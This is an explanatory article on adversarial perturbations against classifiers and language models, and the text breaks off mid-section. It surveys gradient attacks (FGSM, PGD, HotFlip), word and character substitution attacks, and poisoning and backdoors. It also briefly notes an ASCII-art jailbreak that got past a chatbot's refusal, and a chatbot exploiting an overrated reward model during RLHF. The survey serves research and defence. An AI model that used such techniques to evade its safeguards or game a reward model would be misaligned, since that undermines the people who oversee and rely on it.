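# Adversarial perturbations in the training and testing of language models

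## What a worst-case perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a limited change to a machine-learning model's input or training data, chosen by search to make the model perform as badly as possible or give a particular output. The best-known cases come from image classification. A program alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly then mislabels it, often with high confidence. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of the field, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

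Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. The change may be a replaced word, a string of odd characters at the end of a prompt, or a handful of documents that an attacker slips into the training data. Most of the mathematics comes from the work on images, where it is also simplest.

### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradient

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word such as "river" may be a single token, while "riverbank" may take two. Each token has a number that only identifies it. The model calculates with the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it looks up in a table. It passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic governed by its parameters, of which a large model has billions, and produces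 the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A classifier's final step is similar, but it produces a probability for each label.

The loss measures how far the model's output is from a specified output. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the specified output. If a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss for a stretch of text is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

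The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, with one entry for every number that could change. If a model has two inputs and a gradient of (3, −1), raising the first input by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. These figures are approximate because the slopes change as the inputs change. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the model, which keeps the amount of computation low even for very large models. Training uses the slopes with respect to the parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker working on a finished model keeps the parameters fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the input.

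### The perturbation set and the two objectives

A model with parameters θ has loss L(θ, x, y) on an input x whose correct output is y. The attacker adds a change δ, so the model receives x + δ. If δ had no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to change its label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore begins with a perturbation set S, which contains the changes the attacker may make. Everything that follows, including any claim that a model is robust, holds only relative to S.

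In an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss on the correct output as large as possible:

max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular output y′, and looks for the allowed change that makes the loss on y′ as small as possible:

min over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y′)

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls the same pair error-generic and error-specific. The worst-case noise is the member of S that solves the attacker's chosen problem.

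For images, S is nearly always the set of all changes below a certain size. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), built attacks for the three common measures of size, which are all ℓp measures. The ℓ0 size of a change is the number of inputs it alters, so an ℓ0 limit permits drastic changes in a few places. The ℓ2 size is the change's Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single input, so an ℓ∞ limit permits slight changes everywhere. The change (3, 0, −4) has an ℓ0 size of 2, an ℓ2 size of 5 and an ℓ∞ size of 4.

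The most common limit in this literature is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 per pixel. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the limit allows each number to change by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Even for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, S is vast. The image contains 3,072 such numbers, each with up to 17 permitted values, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 permitted images, too many to test one at a time.

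If the limit is too generous, the problem becomes meaningless again. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The limit also only approximates "looks the same to a person". A picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same but lies far outside the 8/255 set. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models has stalled. They describe robustness inside an ℓp limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and add that even this narrow problem remains largely unsolved.

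### Worst-case noise against random noise

A tester can also draw δ at random from S many times and average the loss. This average measures how well a model handles undirected disturbances, such as grain from a low-quality camera, while the maximum loss over S measures how well it handles an opponent. The maximum is never smaller than the average, and it can be orders of magnitude larger in a model with many inputs.

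Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why with a linear model. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, so a change δ in the inputs moves the score by w·δ. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so the score rises by 10 in total. In general, with n inputs, an average absolute weight of m and a limit of ε per input, the worst case moves the score by εmn.

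If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each change, each input still moves the score by 0.001, but about half of the movements are upward and half downward, so they mostly cancel. The average total movement is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.1. The random and worst-case perturbations are equally large by both the ℓ∞ measure (0.01) and the ℓ2 measure (1), and differ only in direction. The chance that the coin tosses raise the score by at least 0.5 is below one in a million, and they raise it by 10 only if all 10,000 signs match the signs of the weights.

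Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct label, as in logistic regression, and the model starts out giving that label a probability of 99%. A random change of typical size lowers the probability to about 98.9% if it happens to hurt. The worst-case change lowers the score by 10, which brings the probability below 0.5%. The gap widens with the number of inputs, since the worst case grows in proportion to n and the random movement in proportion to the square root of n. In an image with a million pixels, an attacker can make a great many small changes that all push the score in the same direction, none of which a person would notice.

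The effect is easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. After a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the original pixels are close to either ink or no ink.

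### Two ways to search

A deep network is not linear, so nobody can read the worst case off its weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats the network as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of x. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on x and compute the loss on the correct output y.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every input number.
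3. Move each input by the full allowance ε, upward where its slope is positive and downward where its slope is negative.

The perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component. The sizes of the components don't matter because an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each input separately, and if the loss is linear, changing every input by the full amount raises it the most. For the two-input model with the gradient (3, −1) and a limit of 0.01, the method gives δ = (0.01, −0.01) and an expected rise in the loss of 0.04. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the target y′ and steps in the opposite direction. A larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but also makes the change easier to see, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

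Perturbations computed from a single gradient greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks of the time. With ε = 0.25, a neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues then tried to harden this kind of network with random noise. When they trained it on images with 0.25 added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, it still misclassified 86.2% of the fast-gradient-sign images. With noise drawn from the whole interval between −0.25 and 0.25, the error was 90.4%. The random noise came from the same perturbation set as the attack, but it almost never pointed in the direction that increases the loss most. Training on fast-gradient-sign images themselves, an early form of adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%.

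The arithmetic of the linear example is exact for linear models, and the fast gradient sign method also works on deep networks, but it is still unclear why. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but this explanation has not held up well. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function inside each one. If linearity fully explained the vulnerability, an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that they lie in different regions, and that a path in the direction of the attack crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. Vassilev and colleagues give another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not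 match what people perceive.

Projected gradient descent replaces the one large step with many small ones and computes the gradient afresh after each. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. In their version for images it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point inside S around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
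4. Project the result back into S. Under an ℓ∞ limit this means that any input which has moved further than ε from its original value returns to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. On small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and 7 steps. If a pixel's original value is 120, its random start is 117 and its slope stays positive, it climbs to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to the limit of 128, where it stays. Other pixels may reverse direction partway because the slope changes from one point to the next, a correction that the single-step method cannot make.

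Extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist such attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, to 50.0% under 7 rounds of projected gradient descent and to 45.8% under 20 rounds. The three attacks used the same network and perturbation set and differed only in how well they searched. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better search may find a change that this one missed.

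To check whether the search was missing much better changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they granted that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist where such a search does not find them. They then trained networks against the attack, which makes the maximization the inner half of a min–max problem.

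### From spam filters to deep networks

The problem is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and then to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, among others, showed that spammers could get past linear spam filters by altering their messages. These filters add up weights for the words in a message, so they are linear models like the one in the example above. Spammers had a commercial reason to look for their weaknesses.

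In 2013 two groups independently thought of using gradients for the search. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they later posted online, they took a classifier that separates malicious from harmless samples and followed the gradient to make a malicious sample look as harmless as possible. They proposed that designers use the method to compare classifiers before deploying one.

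In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues studied image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They fixed a target label and looked for the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that would produce it while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This reverses the formulation that fixes the size of the change and asks how far the loss can move. Because the problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the target label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. The same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on different parts of the data, so the phenomenon was unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

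Their search had to run a slow optimisation for every image. A year later, the fast gradient sign method needed only one gradient per image, which made it practical to produce adversarial examples continually during training. Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the gradient step several times, and the work of Mądry and colleagues followed in 2017.

### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

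All of these attacks change the input to a model that has already been trained. Vassilev and colleagues call them evasion attacks and distinguish them from poisoning attacks, which take place during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data, and the damage appears when the trained model is used. The perturbation set then consists of changes to training examples, and its size might be the number of examples the attacker controls. This makes the search harder, because the attacker has to know what the model would learn from a candidate change to judge it.

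In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons training examples so that the model learns to respond to a particular trigger, and later puts the trigger into an input. It is the only kind of attack in the taxonomy that requires control of both training and test data.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Both search methods above need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. This is called white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues use the term in two senses. In their general classification it means full knowledge of the system, including the training data, while in their account of evasion it means knowledge of the architecture and parameters, which is the sense relevant to computing a gradient. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such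 as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Black-box access slows an attacker down but doesn't prevent the attack. If the model returns its probabilities, the attacker can estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can test different inputs to find the boundary between labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this sort usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to create adversarial examples, and try those on the original model, since adversarial examples tend to work on other models too.

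Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system. Testers grant it to find out how the system fares against the strongest opponent, and to keep a defence from looking good only because the attacker did not know about it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and Vassilev and colleagues report that many published defences failed once someone tried one. The worst case is a standard for measuring models, and actual attackers are often cruder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not optimised anything.

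### Why the formulas do not fit text as they stand

Every method so far requires that adding a small number to an input produces another valid input. This works for images, where changing a pixel value from 120 to 121 gives a slightly different picture. It doesn't work for token numbers, because there are no fractional tokens and consecutive numbers can stand for unrelated text. If "river" is token 4,517, then token 4,518 may be a comma or part of a surname.

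The embeddings are vectors of ordinary numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to them. An attacker can compute that gradient and add 0.01 to each number in the embedding of "river". But the new vector is very probably not the embedding of any token, so it matches no text that a person could type. If the attacker then applies the projection step and rounds it to the nearest real embedding, the result will usually be "river" again. Reaching a different token requires a large change, and the gradient gives the slope of the loss only near the starting point. Rando and colleagues count this among the reasons why gradient methods work less well on text than on images. Trying every possibility is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens.

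The limit on size is also a problem for text. Changing each pixel by 8/255 leaves a picture of a cat recognizable, but deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A large edit can also preserve meaning. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that replaced a forbidden word with a drawing of the word made from keyboard characters. This changed nearly all of the word's tokens but not its meaning, and a chatbot that refused the plain word responded to the drawing. If the meaning is supposed to stay the same, S for text must be limited to edits that preserve it, and no distance formula can determine which edits those are. The search must then be restricted to real tokens, unless the attacker can change the embeddings directly and doesn't need the result to be text.

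## Replacing words to fool a text classifier

Film reviews are the usual test case for adversarial perturbations in text. The attacker takes a review that a classifier correctly labels as positive and replaces a few words, so that the classifier calls it negative while a human reader would still call it positive. With x′ for the altered text, the untargeted attack becomes:

max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y), subject to: x′ differs from x in at most r words, and sim(x, x′) ≥ τ

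The first condition is an edit budget, an ℓ0 limit counted in words. The second is meant to preserve meaning: the function sim scores the similarity of two texts, and τ is the lowest score the attacker may accept. Together the two conditions define the perturbation set S. The similarity score only approximates sameness of meaning, and most of the dispute over these attacks is about how good the approximation is.

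### Scoring every replacement with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to use gradients even though tokens are discrete. Their method, *HotFlip*, uses the gradient to rank the real words that could go into each position.

Suppose the word a, with embedding e_a, stands at some position in the text, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing a with the word b changes the embedding by e_b − e_a. If the loss were linear, it would rise by the product of that change and the slope, which gives the score:

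score(a → b) = (e_b − e_a) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive the score from one-hot vectors, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. Replacing word a with word b changes the vector by −1 at a's place and +1 at b's, so the estimated rise is the slope for b minus the slope for a. In a model that looks up embeddings in a table, the slope for b is e_b · g, so the two forms give the same score.

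Suppose a positive review contains the word "good", with embedding (1, 0), and the gradient there is (2, −1). The candidate replacements are "decent" at (1.5, 0.5) and "bad" at (1.2, −1). Changing "good" to "decent" moves the embedding by (0.5, 0.5), for a score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Changing it to "bad" moves the embedding by (0.2, −1), for a score of 0.2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 1.4. An attacker with no similarity condition would choose "bad", but that would make the review less positive, so the classifier would be right to change its label.

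A synonym constraint is meant to prevent this. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and equals 1 when they are the same. For "good" and "decent" it is 1.5/√2.5, or about 0.95. For "good" and "bad" it is 1.2/√2.44, or about 0.77, so the constraint rejects "bad" and the attacker must use "decent", which has just over a third of the estimated gain of "bad". *OutFlip* (2021) adapts the method to produce training data. It defines the word-level problem as a search for the position and replacement word with the highest score, subject to a similarity threshold and the condition that both words are the same part of speech.

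A 20-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allow about a million single replacements, and testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier. The method scores them all with one forward and one backward pass. To change several words, the attacker uses beam search, which keeps the few most promising altered texts after each replacement and computes new gradients for each. The scores are only estimates, because gradients predict the effect of small changes best, and replacing a word usually changes its embedding by a large amount.

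Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text character by character. They tested it on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, and let it change up to 10% of the characters. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when they counted only wrong labels with at least 0.9 confidence. In an item about Soweto's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy in identifying the topic was 87.5% on the original items and 85.7% on the altered ones. Adversarial training on such flips reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, and the classifier also made slightly fewer mistakes on unaltered text.

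Words were much harder to attack. Besides the cosine threshold, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and they did not replace stop words such as "the". With one or two replacements, they fooled the classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one hostile review that conceded the film had a good name, replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the label.

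### TextFooler

Two years later, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported far higher success rates without using gradients at all. Their attack, TextFooler, needs only the classifier's label and confidence for each text it submits. It runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. That fall is the word's importance. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the probability of the new label.
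2. Sort the words by importance and remove stop words from the list.
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms, which are words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a table of embeddings.
4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech. Insert each of the others into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector, puts the new text too far from the old one.
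5. Submit the surviving texts to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the replacement that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

If a classifier gives "a good film" a 90% probability of being positive and "a film" 60%, the importance of "good" is 0.3. The embeddings in the third step are counter-fitted, which means their makers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. Ordinary embeddings often place "good" close to "bad", because the two words occur in similar sentences.

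Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of model on seven datasets, using 1,000 test examples from each. The strongest was BERT, a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters, which they had trained further for each task. In the two entailment tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
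|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | reviews of services | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | news topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | real or fake article | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | entailment | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
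| MultiNLI | entailment | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Older networks did even worse. Changing about one word in twenty cut one recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%.

Much of the attack's strength comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues used the same synonym procedure but changed the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on the MR reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack.

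Jin and colleagues also asked people to check 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases for MR and 85% for SNLI, and on average rated the similarity of the two texts at 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1. Jin and colleagues acknowledged errors, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing the ransom money to another.

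### How many edits kept the meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that these ratings were too generous, because people may call two sentences similar merely for sharing most of their words. They asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one altered review, a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits, 32% of GeneticAttack's, and 38% of edits overall.

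They then ran TextFooler's search again under stricter constraints. Using human ratings to choose the thresholds, they raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between passages, and they rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The judges now rated preservation of meaning at about 4 on average, but the attack usually failed:

| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's constraints | Success with stricter constraints |
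|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Nearly all of the fall in success rate came from the similarity thresholds. Removing the word-similarity threshold raised the rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points on any dataset. TextFooler's high success rate was therefore largely due to its perturbation set, which contained many texts whose meaning had changed.

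Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym replacement when the replacements must preserve meaning and grammar. The evidence supports this for the searches they tried. Under the same strict constraints on the MR reviews, GeneticAttack's more thorough search succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but it used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. However, a word-similarity threshold of 0.9 probably also excludes some good synonyms, and only a proof that covers every permitted replacement could rule out successful attacks that both searches missed.

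The lists of candidate replacements are another weakness. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) checked replacements against WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Of 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that draws its synonyms from WordNet itself, only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms of another sense of the word. "Urge", for instance, is a synonym of "recommend", but not in the sense of recommending a film. Counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler uses, did worse, with an average of about one WordNet synonym of any sense in a list of 30 candidates. The test is strict because every word outside WordNet's synonym sets counts as a bad replacement, and readers might accept some of those words.

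In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 readers about reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. The readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer, and they identified about half of the changed words when asked to find them.

The results behind this average differ widely between attacks. Readers labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is not significantly below their score on the originals, but only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. BAE and CLARE take their candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. These candidates fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "a good film".

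TextFooler's edits often damage a review's meaning or grammar but still leave readers in little doubt about whether the reviewer liked the film, so Jin and colleagues and Morris and colleagues could both be right. Such a review is a valid example for finding a sentiment classifier's mistakes, even if it is clumsy. But a phishing email also has to convince the person who opens it, so clumsy wording can make the attack fail even after the email has passed the filter.

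More recent ratings of TextFooler's style are no better. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to rate the difference from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The averages were 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for customer reviews. Changes to names did particularly badly. For example, in a review by a customer who had imported cables from the US and China, the attack replaced "china" with "porcelain". When Tonni and colleagues added constraints against such changes, readers preferred the results.

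All these ratings are for attacks that choose one word at a time from a list. In a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi cautions that the 378-reader study predates the surge in large language models, whose fluent text may seem much less suspicious.

### Changing characters instead of words

A misspelt word usually keeps its meaning, because readers correct it without effort. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that researchers gave up on character edits too early. Their attack, Charmer, replaces the similarity score with a limit on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Hallo" and 2 from "Haloo". The perturbation set contains every text within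 distance k of the original, and its size grows exponentially with k.

Charmer therefore searches one edit at a time. It tests every position, including the gaps between characters, by putting a space there and measuring the loss. At the 20 positions with the highest loss, it tries deletion and every character in the alphabet, then keeps the edit that raises the loss most. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches the edit limit, which is 10 for most datasets.

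Charmer fooled BERT on every sentence tested from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with an average of 1.5 character edits. TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of the same sentences and changed 17 characters on average. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used Llama 2-Chat, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, as a classifier. A faster version of Charmer fooled it on 95.5% of the sentences, compared with 85.8% for TextFooler.

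Character attacks face two standard objections. One is that people notice the misspellings, which is why Dyrmishi and colleagues left such attacks out of their study. Charmer makes few edits, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and even a one-letter edit can change the meaning, as when "not" becomes "now". The other objection is that a spelling corrector can undo the edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on a defence that gives similarly spelled words the same representation. Its designers had assumed that an attacker uses only lowercase English letters, leaves the first and last letter of each word alone, doesn't edit words shorter than four characters and never edits a word twice. Under all these rules, Charmer succeeded 0.96% of the time. When the researchers dropped only the lowercase rule, its success rate rose to 98.1%.

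Adversarial training worked better, but only against the kind of edit used in training. With one character edit allowed, Charmer fooled an ordinary BERT classifier on 64.0% of sentences and a classifier trained on Charmer's examples on 20.3%. TextFooler's success rate was 95.2% against both classifiers. Training on a word-level attack lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.4% but did not help against character edits. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.4% to 87.2% after training on character edits and to 80.9% after training on word edits.

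### Models that score text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies these attacks to retrievers, rerankers and reward models, all of which score text. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, and a reranker reads the query together with each of the best passages and puts them in order. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the chatbot to produce responses that get high scores.

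An attack's success is easier to define when the model under attack scores texts. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or edits a response that people had rejected until it outscores the one they had chosen. Tamber and colleagues can therefore count failures without checking whether the edits preserved the text's meaning. However, they allowed up to 512 rounds of editing with 256 candidates in each, and that many edits might occasionally make an irrelevant passage relevant.

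Three attacks edited existing text: simple edits, such as swapped characters and duplicated words; HotFlip replacements chosen by gradient; and replacements proposed by a masked language model. Against models with no special training, all three succeeded more than 93% of the time on every kind of model. The retriever was the weakest, and HotFlip needed an average of 16 rounds to push an irrelevant passage to the top of its collection of 8.8 million. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted as a success if the score rose. It worked on 31.2% of attempts against the retriever, 21.1% against the reranker and 2.3% against the reward model.

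The researchers then trained each model against one type of attack and tested it against the others. The results for the reward model were as follows, with the average number of rounds in brackets (a failed attack counts as 512):

| Training against | Simple edits | HotFlip | Masked-model replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
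| simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined training also included noise in the embeddings. Training against simple edits more than doubled the work an attacker needed to succeed with simple edits and nearly doubled it for HotFlip, so the protection carried over to HotFlip. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found less carryover between character and word attacks, perhaps because the simple edits here included changes to whole words. Replacements from a masked language model still succeeded at least 96% of the time regardless of the training, and that attack does not need the target model's parameters.

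Protection carried over less well between editing and insertion attacks. Training the reranker on inserted sentences cut the success rate of insertion from 21.1% to 0.2%, but HotFlip's success rate rose from 97.9% to 100%, and HotFlip needed fewer rounds. Training it on simple edits slightly raised the success rate of insertion, to 23.0%. Unlike the BERT classifiers, these models lost little or nothing on ordinary benchmarks.

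In RLHF, the chatbot acts as the attacker, since training rewards it for any text that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward model that had received the combined training, then had another language model compare the answers. With the lighter of two penalties for drifting from the original chat model, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the second reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 42.6%. With the heavier penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are statistically significant but small, and the language model used as the judge may have weaknesses of its own.

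## Random edits and worst-case edits to the same prompt

To measure how much the search contributes to an attack's success, a tester has to draw random edits and searched edits from the same perturbation set and compare the losses. The success rate alone does not show this, because a model that fails on 60% of the altered prompts may be fragile to almost any change or only to the few that a search picks out.

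### Three measures on one perturbation set

Let S contain every altered prompt x′ that the attacker may make from x, and suppose that a random draw picks each of them with equal probability. The model's robustness on this prompt then has at least three summaries:

average loss = the mean of L(θ, x′, y) over S

99% quantile = the smallest q such that at least 99% of the prompts in S have a loss of q or less

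maximum loss = max over x′ ∈ S of L(θ, x′, y)

The invented figures below are for three models and a prompt with 1,000 permitted edits. A loss of 0.10 corresponds to a 90% probability for the correct answer, 0.30 to 74%, 2.00 to 14% and 6.00 to 0.2%.

| Model | Loss on the 1,000 edits | Average | 99% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 on all | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 on 950, 2.00 on 50 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
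| C | 0.10 on 999, 6.00 on one | 0.11 | 0.10 | 6.00 |

Model C has the best average, the best quantile and by far the worst maximum. Model A has the worst average, but no permitted edit makes it fail. A tester who tries 100 random edits is more than 99% likely to hit one of model B's bad edits, but only about 10% likely to hit one of model C's.

Some published measures of robustness are averages. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the expected probability that a system keeps its decision when its input changes slightly. If all edits were equally likely, model C would score 0.999.

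Random testing can bound the quantile. If 1,000 random edits cause no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the edits in S would cause one. But there are about 10^31 ways to replace five tokens in a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, so more than 10^28 harmful edits could remain.

### Random and searched replacements at the same positions

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random edits with edits found by search in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using 300 Wikipedia passages as inputs to six language models. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. All are very small by current standards.

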